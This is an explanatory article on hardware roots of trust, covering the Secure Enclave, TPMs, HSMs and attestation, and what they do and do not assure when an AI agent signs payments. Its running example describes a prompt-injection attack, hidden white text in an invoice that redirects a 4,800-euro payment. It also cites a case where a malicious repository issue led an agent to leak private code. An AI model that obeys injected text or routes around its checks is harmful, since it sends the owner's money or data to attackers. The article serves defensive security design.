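# Hardware roots of trust and AI agents: what the Secure Enclave and similar chips can assure, and what software-only deployments lack

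## What is a hardware root of trust, and what has it to do with an AI agent's actions?

A hardware root of trust is a hardware component that is assumed to behave correctly and is the basis for trusting a system's other components. Examples include Apple's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor built into the company's chips, and the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security component of PCs. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *roots of trust* more briefly as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted".

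NIST's *Roots of Trust* (2016) explains that many protection mechanisms depend on software and on every layer beneath it, so a flaw in any layer can undo them. Designers therefore put the root of trust in hardware so that malware cannot tamper with it.

An AI agent, meaning an AI model together with the program that lets it take actions through tools, needs keys and passwords to do anything important. Coding agents use them to push code, publish packages and run cloud servers. According to *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a proposed design for agents' credentials, the model and any malware on the same machine can read these secrets. Agents also sign documents and software releases, and *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) found the signing keys in equally exposed places, such as plain files and program memory. Anyone who copies such a key can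 act in the agent's name from any computer. Moving the key into hardware prevents copying, but it is less obvious what else it prevents.

### A payment of 4,800 euros

Suppose an employee of a small company asks an AI agent to pay a supplier's 4,800-euro invoice. The money should go to the supplier's account, A, but an attacker wants it sent to account B.

The agent opens the invoice, reads the amount and the account number, and composes a payment order. The order then goes to the mediator, a program that all the agent's actions must pass through and that can sign or refuse them. The mediator checks the order against the company's rules, such as whether the supplier is on the approved list and whether the amount is under the limit. If the order passes, the mediator has it signed with the company's private key and sends it to the bank. The bank is the relying party, which must decide whether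 to accept the action. It checks the signature, finds it valid and moves the money. Real payment systems involve more parties and checks, but this simple chain is enough to show where an attack can enter.

The attacker can write in the invoice itself, in white letters on a white background, that the supplier has changed banks and payment should go to account B. This is prompt injection, text placed in what an agent reads so that the agent follows an attacker's instruction. The agent has to read documents from outsiders to do its job, so Ganesan counts any text it reads as a potential command. In a 2025 case he cites, a malicious issue (a kind of bug report) in a public code repository led an agent to read private repositories and publish their contents.

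The attacker has other methods. If the private key sits in a file, the attacker can copy the file and sign an order for account B directly. With more control over the computer, the attacker can replace the mediator with a version that skips the rules, or change A to B between the check and the signature. If somebody has saved the company's web-banking password on the same machine, the attacker can bypass the mediator by logging in with it.

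Key-protecting hardware was built to stop only one of these attacks, the theft of the key. Sambrook and Sovio trace a request through their prototype in twenty numbered steps, from the user's first sentence to the signed result. Two of those steps cross into the hardware. The others are for setting up the session, checking the request, sometimes asking a human, and logging and returning the result.

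### Keys, hashes and signatures

A digital signature depends on a pair of mathematically linked keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and hands out the public key freely; the company in the example has registered its public key with the bank. To sign an order, a program first computes the order's hash, a short fingerprint of fixed length. By the definition that NIST uses, nobody can feasibly find an input that yields a hash chosen in advance, or two different inputs that yield the same one. If *m* is the payment order, *H* the hash function, *sk* the private key and *pk* the public key, the signature is

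*s* = Sign(*sk*, *H*(*m*))

and the bank accepts the order if Verify(*pk*, *H*(*m*), *s*) succeeds. Changing one digit of the account number on the way to the bank changes *H*(*m*), and the check fails.

NIST's *Digital Signatures* says a valid signature provides assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence, which makes it hard for the signatory to deny having signed. But if the attacker gets an order for account B signed with the real key, the same evidence counts against the company.

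A signature shows which key produced a record but not what software was running at the time, as Sokolov (2026) points out in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*. Any program that can get the private key to operate on the hash can sign an order, and a signed order for account B passes the bank's check as easily as one for account A. The signature also doesn't show that the order is new. Anderson, in *Security Engineering*, compares this with a seven-month-old cheque, which may be unaltered but is worthless where local law makes cheques lapse after six months. A payment order therefore needs a serial number, or a random value that the bank has just issued, so that the bank can refuse a second copy.

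The claim that only the holder of a private key can sign with it also depends on mathematics, and some of that mathematics came into doubt in late 2026. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed but could not give all the details. He advised assuming that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography is affected. Both are very widely used, and Apple's *The Secure Enclave* lists both among the algorithms that the Enclave's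 public-key hardware supports.

Keeping a private key inside a chip doesn't protect it from someone who can compute it from the public key. Hardware may also make the problem slower to fix. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the US National Security Agency told operators of these systems to prioritize quantum-resistant hardware roots of trust, because the hardware may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase.

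### What "trusted" means

Computer security uses "trusted" differently from ordinary speech, where it means reliable. Anderson adopts the NSA's definition, in which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. In his example, an NSA employee caught selling key material to a foreign diplomat was trusted but not trustworthy. Red Hat's *What is a Trusted Computing Base?* (2021) likewise describes a "trusted" part as one that is critical to security, whether or not it is secure.

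The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. *Why Trust is Bad for Security* (Gollmann, 2006) quotes this 1985 definition from the US Department of Defense. How much the base includes depends on what the policy requires.

If the company's private key is in a file, the promise that nobody can copy it depends on the operating system and every program with permission to read the file. If the key is in the Secure Enclave, the promise depends only on the Enclave, the software inside it and Apple's manufacture of both. Apple designed the Enclave to keep data secure even when an attacker controls the main operating system.

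For the promise that the company pays suppliers only at the account it has on file, the trusted base again includes the mediator, along with the supplier list and the operating system under both, because a failure in any of them can send 4,800 euros to account B. The same chip removes very little from the list of things that have to work for this promise to hold.

Designers try to keep the agent off that list. Ganesan treats the agent and every process it starts as untrusted, and so do Sambrook and Sovio, because an agent reads text that attackers may have written. Under this approach, the payment to account B should fail even when the agent follows the hidden line in the invoice.

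A root of trust is the part of the trusted computing base that nothing else checks. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM, defined roots of trust in its 2004 glossary as components that must always behave as expected, because nobody can detect their misbehaviour. Gollmann quotes this definition but objects that the glossary then moves from parts one has to rely on to the trustworthiness of the whole platform. Trusted computing bases, he writes, "do not guarantee trust, they ask for it". Builders can partly remedy this by measuring components cryptographically, opening their code to audit and making tampering visible. Red Hat recommends all three, but concedes that nobody can yet meaningfully measure or audit some parts, including the main processor.

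### The hardware and the two profiles

Five kinds of component come up repeatedly in work on agents' keys.

- The Secure Enclave has its own processor and protected memory inside Apple's chips, and is present in every Mac with Apple silicon and every iPhone since the 5s. Apple's *Hardware security overview* applies the term "hardware root of trust" to unchangeable start-up code laid down in a chip at manufacture, and the Enclave has such code of its own.
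- A TPM holds keys and records what software a PC loaded as it started.
- A hardware security module (HSM) is a dedicated device that stores keys and performs cryptographic operations, typically for an organisation's servers.
- A secure element is a tamper-resistant chip of the kind found in smart cards and SIM cards, which runs small applications and keeps their keys.
- A server trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated area in which a program runs protected from the rest of the machine. Intel SGX and AMD SEV are examples.

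For an agent's owner, the main difference between these kinds of hardware is whether the owner's program can run inside. A program that requests an operation from an HSM, a TPM or a smart card normally gets back only the result. It refers to the key by a handle, a number that is meaningless outside the current session. A server trusted execution environment can hold the mediator as well as the key, so the owner doesn't have to trust the host operating system to protect the mediator's memory and code.

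A deployment has a hardware-rooted profile when hardware protects its keys, and sometimes its checks, and the deployment can show this by attestation. Attestation is signed evidence about a device, a key or the loaded software that another party can check. In a software-only profile, only the operating system and ordinary programs protect the keys and checks. Ganesan grades the same range in four steps. The first is keys in ordinary software, and the second is keys in an operating system's keystore without hardware isolation. The third is keys in dedicated hardware, with the host's software left unisolated, and he puts both the TPM and the Secure Enclave here. In the fourth, a trusted execution environment isolates the agent's code as well as the keys. The first two steps are software-only and the last two are hardware-rooted.

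The profiles describe deployments rather than products, and many real systems mix profiles. The company might keep its payment key in a Mac's Secure Enclave but run the mediator as an ordinary background program, which leaves the mediator's check without a hardware root. The same Mac might also store the password for an accounting service in a text file.

The name "TPM" does not guarantee a physical chip. The Trusted Computing Group's *What is a Root-of-Trust (RoT)?* describes a vTPM as a software version that performs a TPM's key functions. Sambrook and Sovio developed their prototype on SoftHSMv2, a program that imitates a hardware keystore, and then moved to a real TPM by changing one line of configuration. A bank therefore cannot treat a standard hardware interface as evidence that there is hardware behind it. Sokolov, who tested an attestation scheme on an emulated TPM, states that the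 result demonstrates feasibility but gives no hardware-rooted guarantee.

### Five questions for the bank

The bank receives an order and a signature. To know whether it should pay, it would need answers to five separate questions.

1. Who can use the key? The attacker may have a copy, or may be able to make the company's own machine sign.
2. What software asked for the signature? It could be the mediator that the company installed, an altered version of it, or some other program on the same computer.
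3. What exactly did the key sign? The mediator may have checked an order for account A while the bytes that reached the key named account B.
4. Did a person approve this payment? The employee asked the agent to pay an invoice, which is not the same as approving 4,800 euros to a particular account.
5. Did any path avoid the check? The saved web-banking password is such a path. Engineers call its absence complete mediation: every path to a protected effect passes through the check.

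Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Sokolov's scheme returns separate verdicts on two of them, authorisation and the state of the platform. An action can carry a valid authorisation in the agent's log while the hardware evidence shows that the machine was not running the software its operator claimed. Conversely, a mediator that has not been tampered with, running on a machine that has not been tampered with, will sign an order for account B if its rules cover the supplier's name and the amount but not the account number.

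A non-exportable key can be used inside a device, but the device's normal functions never copy it out. If the bank has good evidence that the key is of this kind, it can conclude that the signature came from the company's device and not from a copy of the key on the attacker's laptop. The bank still does not know who or what on that device was able to request the signature. Sambrook and Sovio describe the attack as moving from reading the key to convincing the agent to invoke it. Instead of stealing a key file, an attacker can try to instruct the agent through a line of white text in an invoice.

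## How does the Secure Enclave protect a key, and what can it not see?

Suppose the company moves its payment key into the Secure Enclave of the Mac where the agent works. The agent, the mediator and macOS all run on the Mac's main processor. They can send the Enclave requests and receive results, but they cannot read its working memory.

Public knowledge of the Secure Enclave's design comes largely from Apple, mainly through its *Apple Platform Security* guide. Apple updated the guide in January 2026 and again slightly in March, according to TidBITS's *What's New in Apple's Platform Security Guide*. Outside laboratories also test the Enclave's cryptographic software against FIPS 140-3, a US government standard, though Apple lists the version released in 2025 as not yet certified.

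### Starting up

The main processor sends a copy of sepOS, the Enclave's operating system, to the boot ROM, the Enclave's unchangeable start-up code. The boot ROM copies sepOS into protected memory and then checks its hash and signature. If the signature is valid for this device, sepOS starts; otherwise, the Enclave is unusable until the chip resets.

The boot ROM copies sepOS out of ordinary memory before checking it, because malware on the main processor could otherwise swap in a different version between the check and the copy. An attacker exploits the same kind of gap by changing account A to account B after the mediator's check but before the signature.

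Apple cannot repair a flaw in a boot ROM after selling the chip, so newer chips, including every Apple silicon Mac chip, have a further safeguard called the Boot Monitor. It resets the Enclave's processor, computes its own hash of the loaded sepOS, and only then lets sepOS run. The Enclave's public-key hardware combines this hash with a secret unique to the chip to produce certain keys. An altered sepOS has a different hash, so it gets different keys and cannot open what the old keys protected. Apple designed this to work even if the boot ROM has a vulnerability.

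Once sepOS is running, it shares no processor core with other software. This helps protect against side-channel attacks, in which malware on the same core infers secrets from effects such as timing. The Enclave also runs at a lower clock speed, and circuits monitor its voltage and frequency. Outside the safe range for either, electronics can malfunction and skip a security check. If the circuits detect a value outside that range, the Enclave's clocks stop until the next reset.

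### Memory, secrets and storage

The Enclave's working memory is a reserved region of the device's ordinary memory. Each time the device starts, the boot ROM generates a random key for this region. When the Enclave writes a block of data, a hardware engine encrypts the block and stores it with an authentication tag, a short code that nobody can compute without the key. The engine checks the tag when the Enclave reads the block back. If the tag doesn't match, the Enclave stops accepting requests until the device restarts.

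With tags alone, an attacker could save an old block with its valid tag and put both back later. Since the A11 chip, each tag has therefore included a number that changes with every write. A tree of further checks protects these numbers, and its root is in memory inside the Enclave, where the attacker cannot restore an old value.

The memory key lasts only until the next restart, so the Enclave relies on its unique ID (UID), a random value fused into the chip at manufacture, to protect lasting secrets. On chips since the A9, the Enclave generates the UID with its own random number generator and writes it to the fuses. Apple says that neither it nor its suppliers therefore have a copy, but a buyer cannot verify this. Even sepOS cannot read the keys that the hardware derives from the UID. It can only use them through the hardware to encrypt, decrypt or sign.

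The random number generator matters because a secret key is secure only if attackers can't predict it. It draws on several ring oscillators, which are loops of circuitry with slightly irregular timing, and a standard algorithm then processes their output.

The Enclave has no permanent storage. Current devices pair it with a separate chip, the Secure Storage Component, over an encrypted connection that no other part of the device can use. Since autumn 2020 this chip has included what Apple calls counter lockboxes. Each holds a random salt, a value for checking the passcode, a count of attempts and a maximum. To open one, the Enclave sends a value computed from the user's passcode and the UID. The storage chip first adds one to the count. If the count is now over the maximum, the chip erases the lockbox. Otherwise it checks the value and, if it is correct, releases the secret needed to decrypt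 the user's data and resets the count to zero. Because the count goes up before the check, an attacker can't stop a failed guess from being counted by cutting the power as soon as it fails.

### How long it takes to guess six digits

A passcode shows what tying a secret to one device achieves. A six-digit passcode has only a million possible values. If *N* is the number of values, *t* the time per guess and *p* the number of machines guessing in parallel, trying every value takes

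*T* = *N* × *t* / *p*

Apple's *Passcodes and passwords* explains that the system mixes the passcode with the UID, so every guess has to run on the device. Apple deliberately makes each guess take about 80 milliseconds. With no limit on attempts, trying all million six-digit passcodes would take about 22 hours, and an attacker would succeed after about 11 hours on average. MacRumors' *iPhone Cracking Methods Like GrayKey Box Can Guess a Six-Digit Password* (2018) reported the same 11-hour average, which is what one would expect from a tool that bypassed the attempt limits but not the 80-millisecond delay.

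A copied file, such as an encrypted phone backup that an Apple user stores on a computer, is not tied to a device in this way. Apple's *Keybags for Data Protection* says that the system runs the backup password through 10 million rounds of a standard function to slow guessing, but that an attacker could in theory spread the work over many computers. In the table below, only the 80 milliseconds is Apple's figure. The guessing speeds for copied files are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic.

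| What the attacker has | Time per guess | Machines | Time for a million guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device, with attempt limits bypassed | 0.08 seconds | 1 | 22 hours |
| A copied file with a fast password check | 0.0000001 seconds (assumed) | 1 | 0.1 seconds |
| A copied file with a very slow password check | 5 seconds (assumed) | 1 | 58 days |
| The same slow file | 5 seconds (assumed) | 1,000 | 83 minutes |

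A slow password check raises *t*, the time each guess takes, but an attacker can rent more machines to raise *p*, the number of guesses made in parallel. Binding the secret to the device keeps *p* at one because every guess has to run on that device.

Limits on passcode guesses also help protect the key. On an iPhone's lock screen, the delays between guesses add up to 12 hours and 21 minutes by the ninth failure, and a tenth failure disables the phone. Ten guesses have a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a randomly chosen six-digit passcode.

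On a Mac, Apple does not enforce its limits on password attempts after the user has logged in, because malware could otherwise use up the attempts on purpose and destroy the owner's data. An office agent typically works on a Mac whose owner has logged in, so malware there could guess passwords without those limits. A six-digit password would then last a day at most, while six random characters drawn from lowercase letters and digits would last more than five and a half years.

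The payment key itself is a much longer random number, so nobody would try to guess it. The Enclave binds it to the device in a similar way, so an attacker who copies the encrypted key to a faster computer cannot decrypt it there.

### The fingerprint sensor

According to Apple's *Biometric security*, the main processor forwards fingerprint scans from a built-in Touch ID sensor to the Secure Enclave but cannot read them. Each sensor and its Enclave receive a shared key at the factory. They use it to agree on a fresh session key, which encrypts and authenticates the scans. Malware that controls macOS could presumably block a scan, but it could not read one or make a forged scan appear to come from the sensor.

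The Enclave compares the scan with the enrolled fingerprints and produces a yes or no. A yes means that an enrolled finger touched the sensor, but the scan contains no information about why the person touched it.

Apple has a stronger way to confirm what a user wants. Its *Secure intent and connections to the Secure Enclave* describes a physical link from a button to the Enclave, designed so that even software with full control of the operating system cannot fake a press. The two uses it names are confirming Apple Pay transactions and pairing a Touch ID keyboard with a Mac. It mentions no way for another company's program to use the link for its own payments.

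### Creating the payment key

The mediator starts by asking the Enclave to generate a key pair, because the company's existing key cannot be imported. Apple's *Protecting keys with the Secure Enclave* says that having no way to move an unencrypted key in or out is fundamental to the Enclave's security. The company therefore has to register the new public key with the bank and ask it to stop accepting the old one, since copies of the old private key may still exist.

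The bank cannot tell from the new public key whether the private key is in hardware. An Apple engineer wrote in the developer forum thread *way to attest that a Secure Enclave key is hardware-bound on macOS* that there is "nothing special" about the public key's bits. Proving the key's origin requires attestation, which Apple provides for apps through its App Attest service.

For years the Enclave offered outside developers only one kind of key, on the P-256 elliptic curve, and some of Apple's documentation still lists only that kind. Apple's 2025 operating systems, all numbered 26, added post-quantum algorithms. Apple's *Enhancing your app’s privacy and security with quantum-secure workflows* includes code for creating signing keys in the Enclave with ML-DSA, a NIST post-quantum standard, in two sizes, ML-DSA-65 and ML-DSA-87. The Enclave also supports ML-KEM, which two parties can use to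 agree on a secret key but not to sign a payment.

A P-256 key alone now looks like a poor choice for a new payment system because of the doubts about elliptic curves that arose in December 2026. Apple's sample code also shows a hybrid, in which the Enclave signs the same message with an ML-DSA-65 key and a P-256 key. The recipient accepts the message only if both signatures are valid, so an attacker would have to break both algorithms. The bank would have to support the hybrid too. Apple's page for the sample code lists version 26 of the operating system as a requirement and does not name a particular chip, so this hardware root of trust seems easier to update than the ones the NSA warned about.

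A "Secure Enclave key" is stored outside the Enclave. Quinn, an engineer in Apple's developer support team, says in the forum thread *Secure Enclave Cryptokit* that this is commonly misunderstood, and partly blames an old title of Apple's documentation. The Enclave wraps the private key, meaning that it encrypts the key so that only the same Enclave can unwrap and use it, and returns the wrapped key to the program. Depending on the programming interface, the wrapped key is then stored in the keychain, which is Apple's database for passwords and keys, or wherever the developer saves it, which can be an ordinary file. The Enclave therefore sets no limit on the number of keys, as Quinn explains in *Inquiry Regarding Secure Enclave Storage Capacity and Key Generation*.

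The company cannot keep a usable backup of the key. If the Mac breaks or something resets the Enclave, the wrapped key is unusable, and the company has to create a new key and register it with the bank.

### Setting the access rule

When the mediator creates the key, it also attaches an access rule. Apple's *SecAccessControlCreateFlags* lists the available conditions:

- `devicePasscode` requires the device's passcode or password.
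- `biometryAny` requires a fingerprint or face, and also accepts fingers enrolled after the key was made.
- `biometryCurrentSet` accepts only the fingers or face enrolled at the time.
- `userPresence` accepts either biometrics or the passcode.
- `watch` requires an Apple Watch.

Developers can join conditions with "and" or "or", and add a password supplied by the program. They must also set the `privateKeyUsage` flag, or the key cannot sign.

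`biometryCurrentSet` is the strictest biometric option for the payment key. Someone who has learned the Mac's password may be able to enrol their own finger, which could then authorise payments under `biometryAny`. `biometryCurrentSet` prevents this by making the key stop working whenever a new finger is enrolled, even if the employee adds it for a legitimate reason. `userPresence` is less restrictive, but it is no stronger than the password.

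Apple's list has no condition that requires a new fingerprint for every signature. The chip enforces the fingerprint check, but how often the employee has to touch the sensor depends partly on ordinary software, namely the program that asks for the signature. That program can supply an authentication context, an object that holds settings and the result of a recent check. According to the sample code in *MASTG DEMO 0043*, from the software security nonprofit OWASP, a developer can set a "reuse duration" in the context, a period in which an earlier check still counts. A company that wants a touch for every payment therefore has to write the mediator to request a new check each time.

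The company could also allow the key to be used without a person's approval. The agent could then pay invoices overnight, but so could any other program that managed to use the key.

### What crosses the boundary

Suppose the mediator has checked an order to pay 4,800 euros to account A and wants a signature with the P-256 key.

1. The mediator computes the hash of the order, which Apple's documentation calls a digest. With the usual function, SHA-256, the digest is 32 bytes long.
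2. The mediator loads the wrapped key and asks for a signature on the digest.
3. The Enclave unwraps the key and checks the access rule. If the rule requires a fingerprint, the system prompts the employee and the Enclave waits for a match.
4. The Enclave computes the signature and returns it. The private key stays inside.

Apple's *SecureEnclave.P256.Signing.PrivateKey* also describes a call that takes the data itself and hashes it with SHA-256. This is more convenient for the programmer, but the signature still depends on the order only through its digest.

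The formula makes this plain. A P-256 signature is a pair of numbers, *r* and *t*. The signer picks a fresh secret number *k*, computes *r* from it using the curve, and then computes

*t* = *k*⁻¹ × (*H*(*m*) + *r* × *sk*) mod *n*

where *H*(*m*) is the digest, *sk* the private key and *n* a fixed public number. The payee and the amount affect the result only through *H*(*m*), from which the Enclave cannot recover them. The formula also shows why *k* has to be unpredictable. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange the equation and solve for *sk*, however well the chip guards its memory.

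### Which checks the chip makes

macOS, not the Enclave, determines whether a request came from the mediator or from another program. According to Apple's *Keychain data protection*, the Enclave evaluates access rules about fingerprints and passcodes, while `securityd`, a background program in the operating system, decides which app may use which keychain item. It checks the app's entitlements, which are permissions that Apple's code-signing system ties to the app and its developer. Apps can share an item only if they come from the same developer and that developer allows it.

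If the developer saves the wrapped key outside the keychain, `securityd` does not protect it. Quinn at first told developers that the Enclave tied each key to the app that created it. A developer then reported that a second program could use a wrapped key, even if that program came from a different developer or had no valid signature. Quinn repeated the experiment between two apps on iOS 26.4.2, got the same result and withdrew the earlier answer. Quinn's two apps shared a storage area, so that test confirms only that a key can move between apps. The more worrying result, that a program without a valid signature could use the key, comes from the developer's report. That developer had used the default settings, and a key set to require a fingerprint would still have required one.

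Kevin Elliott, another Apple engineer, explains in *Protecting sensitive data in memory* that the Enclave cannot securely check which app is calling because its isolation keeps it from "seeing" the rest of the system. It would have to rely on the operating system to identify the app, which would only repeat the keychain's work. The isolation that protects the Enclave from malware also prevents it from getting information about that malware.

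| Check | Where it runs | After an attacker takes over macOS |
|---|---|---|
| Is the Enclave running software that Apple signed? | Enclave boot ROM | Still works |
| Did this Enclave create this key? | Enclave | Still works |
| Has someone met the fingerprint or passcode rule? | Enclave | Still works, but the attacker can choose what to sign |
| May this app use this key? | macOS | The attacker can bypass it |
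| Is account A the supplier's account? | Mediator | The attacker can bypass it |

An attacker may be able to get past the app check without taking over macOS. The docs.rs documentation for *hardware-enclave 0.2.2*, a library for using hardware-protected keys, warns that an attacker who can run code inside a program can call the signing function through the program's own reference to the key. `securityd` can't distinguish a hijacked mediator's requests from the mediator's legitimate ones.

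The mediator also cannot reliably tell whether macOS has been compromised. Elliott gives the example of System Integrity Protection, which stops programs from modifying core parts of macOS. Apple offers apps no interface for checking that this protection is on, because an attacker who had turned it off could make any such interface report that it was on.

### Why the payment rule has to run elsewhere

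Apple gives outside developers no way to move the mediator's rule into the Enclave, where the chip itself could refuse to sign an order for any account except the supplier's. The Enclave's boot ROM starts only a properly signed sepOS, and Apple's developer documentation lists functions for creating and using keys but none for loading a program. On its reference page for *SecureEnclave*, Apple describes it as a "hardware-based key manager", which is accurate for outside developers.

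The company can attach any of Apple's conditions about who is present to its key, but not conditions about the payment, such as a limit of 5,000 euros or a list of approved accounts. Payment rules have to stay in the mediator on the main processor or move to other hardware that can run the company's code.

Windows lets developers run code in an enclave, a protected area that even the core of the operating system cannot read. But text/plain's *The Blind Doorkeeper Problem, or, Why Enclaves are Tricky* (2024), by an engineer on Microsoft's Defender security software, explains why code in the enclave cannot easily identify the program calling it. It would have to compare all of that program's executable memory with a known good version. Accessibility tools and security software often add code to other programs, which would cause false alarms. An attacker could also change the memory between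 the check and the signature. Code in a Windows enclave cannot display anything, so it cannot ask the user directly.

A rule about account numbers would be easier to enforce in the enclave than a rule about callers, because the enclave could copy the whole order into its own memory, check it and sign exactly what it had checked. It would still need a reliable list of suppliers' accounts. If the list came from a file that the attacker could edit, the attacker could add account B and the enclave would approve it.

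The Mac's Enclave does less than that. Suppose malware replaces the order for account A with one for account B just before the mediator requests a signature. The Enclave receives a wrapped key it can open and a 32-byte digest that looks as random as any other. It does not receive the supplier's name, the account number, the invoice with its line of white text, or any record of why the agent requested the payment. The employee, expecting to pay the supplier, touches the sensor, the fingerprint matches, and the Enclave signs the digest.

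## What does attestation prove to a distant service, and what does it leave out?

The bank now has an order and a valid signature. Attestation is supposed to let the bank check whether the private key is in hardware and which software requested the signature.

The common vocabulary for attestation comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. Its *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, January 2023) defines roles and messages that fit many kinds of hardware. One of its first examples is a bank whose systems refuse to transact with a computer that is not known to be in a good state.

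### Attester, verifier and relying party

The company's computer is the attester. It produces evidence, a set of claims about itself, such as the hashes of the software it has loaded. A verifier checks the evidence and issues an attestation result. The bank, as the relying party, reads the result and decides whether to accept the payment. The bank can run its own verifier or use someone else's, in which case it has to trust the operator.

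The verifier needs two kinds of information from outside. Reference values are the claims it expects to see, such as the hash of the mediator's current release. An endorsement is a statement in which another party, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the device's abilities. It may be a certificate stating that a signing key exists only inside the device's hardware. Birkholz and colleagues note that roots of trust usually need such an endorsement because no evidence about them exists.

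The attester must measure the mediator from a part of the machine that the mediator cannot change. If the mediator measured itself, an altered version could report the original's hash.

The result can reach the bank in two ways. In the passport model, the computer gets the result from the verifier and presents it to the bank. It may present the same result to other services later. In the background-check model, the computer sends its evidence to the bank, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result.

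Successful attestation does not show who owns the computer. An attacker can buy the same model, install the same mediator and pass every check. Birkholz and colleagues give the similar example of a business that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. The bank therefore still has to register the company's own key, and can then use attestation to learn more about that key and the machine that holds it.

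### How a TPM accumulates measurements

*RFC 9683* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay) describes the process for routers and other network equipment with a TPM, and PCs work in much the same way. As the machine starts, each stage of software hashes the next stage before running it and sends the hash to the TPM. The TPM only combines the hashes it receives in a set of platform configuration registers (PCRs), and cannot inspect the computer.

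Software cannot write a chosen value into one of these registers. It can only "extend" the register:

new register = *H*(old register ‖ measurement)

Here *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. Suppose, to keep things simple, that the firmware, the boot loader and the core of the operating system all go into one register, with hashes *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃. The register starts at a fixed value *r*₀, and then

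*r*₁ = *H*(*r*₀ ‖ *m*₁)

*r*₂ = *H*(*r*₁ ‖ *m*₂)

*r*₃ = *H*(*r*₂ ‖ *m*₃)

Changing any of the three, or their order, changes *r*₃. If an attacker replaces the boot loader, the firmware records the replacement's hash before the replacement runs. The false loader can extend the register further, but with a sound hash function it can't feasibly find a measurement that produces the expected value. Restarting the machine clears the register but also restarts the measurements from the firmware.

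A single register may hold the combined result of thousands of measurements, so the computer also keeps a log that lists them. The log needs no protection of its own because the verifier can detect changes by repeating the calculation with the logged hashes. If the result matches the register's value, nobody has altered the log, and the verifier can then compare each entry with its reference values.

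By convention, register 0 covers the first firmware, register 4 the boot loader and register 10 whatever the operating system measures. The mediator normally starts after the early boot stages, so it appears in the evidence only if the operating system measures it. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture can do this by recording each program at launch. Without something like it, even if every register value is correct, the bank learns only that the right Linux started and nothing about the program that checks payments.

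The first measurement comes from code that nothing has measured. Fedorkow and colleagues point out that if this measurement is wrong, the whole chain is in question.

### Checking a quote

The TPM reports its registers in a signed statement called a quote. With *ak* as the TPM's private attestation key, *R* as a digest of the chosen registers and *n* as a random number that the verifier has just issued, called a nonce, the quote is in essence

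*q* = Sign(*ak*, (*R*, *n*))

The check goes as follows.

1. The verifier picks *n* and sends it to the computer.
2. The TPM signs *R* and *n*, and the computer returns the quote with the log.
3. The verifier checks the signature, and checks the certificate for the attestation key back to a manufacturer it trusts.
4. It compares the returned nonce with the one it sent. A quote saved from last week contains last week's nonce and fails.
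5. It recalculates the registers from the log and compares the log with its reference values.

Malicious software on a device may stop the device from reporting its own compromise, which Fedorkow and colleagues call the "Lying Endpoint" problem. The attestation key addresses this by signing only what the TPM itself reports, so malware on the main processor can suppress a quote but cannot forge one.

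### What Apple and Google certify

Phone apps do not work with TPM quotes. They use evidence that Apple or Google backs, and the three main schemes cover different things.

Apple's App Attest service starts with a key that the Secure Enclave creates for one app. Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* describes the exchange. The developer's server issues a one-time challenge, Apple's service checks data from the device, and the app receives an attestation with a chain of certificates that ends at Apple's root certificate. The server verifies the chain, confirms that it contains the challenge, and compares the app's identifier with the expected one.

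After that, the key can sign "assertions" about individual requests without any contact with Apple. The signed data can include the payment order and a new challenge. A counter that must rise with each assertion exposes replays. The 2026 systems added evidence of which version of the app is running and how it reached the device, for example through the App Store or as a test release.

On an iPhone, the attestation evidence does not show whether anyone has modified the operating system. In *I-HITL*, a study of how to prove human approval of agents' actions, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) conclude that a service must assume, without being able to check, that the phone is not jailbroken (stripped of Apple's restrictions). They also found that an App Attest key cannot require Face ID at each use.

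Android key attestation mainly describes a key. Before Android 7.0, a remote server could not reliably learn whether a key was in hardware, because the system relied on whatever the layer below reported, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation*. Now the phone can produce a certificate, chained to a Google root, that records where the key is and what it may be used for. According to Breckenridge and colleagues, the certificate shows whether the key is in a trusted execution environment or in a separate chip called StrongBox, whether each use requires the user's authentication and by what method, and which app created the key. It also records the state of verified boot, the phone's check of its operating system at start-up.

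An app's name in that certificate does not by itself prove that the app is unmodified. *Aegon* (Baskaran, Pherwani and Krishnan, 2026), a design for signed receipts from AI agents on Android phones, treats key attestation as proof that the key is in hardware, but relies on Google's Play Integrity service to check whether the app has been modified.

Play Integrity returns a Google-signed verdict on the app and the device. The app verdict reports whether the app matches the version Google Play distributes. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* describes three levels of device verdict, in force since May 2025. "Basic" means a physical Android device, which may be running a modified system. "Device" means a certified device with a locked bootloader and the manufacturer's system image. "Strong" also requires security updates from the last year, a condition Google expected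 to reduce strong verdicts by about 14.5%.

| Scheme | Is the key in hardware? | Which app? | Is the operating system unmodified? | Can it certify a user check at each use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App Attest on iPhone | Yes | Yes | No statement | No |
| App Attest on Mac (macOS 27) | Yes | Yes | Two protection settings | No such condition described |
| Android key attestation | Yes | Names it, but does not show that it is unaltered | State at start-up, recorded when the app created the key | Yes |
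| Play Integrity | Not its subject | Yes, by comparison with Google Play's copy | Yes, at the "device" and "strong" levels | No |

All of these are vulnerable to a device that answers on behalf of others. In Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026), an engineer describes a compromised device that acts as a broker, producing valid attestations for altered apps running elsewhere. Apple offers servers an approximate count of the keys an app has attested on one device in the past 30 days. A high count is suspicious, but an honest user who keeps reinstalling the app also raises it.

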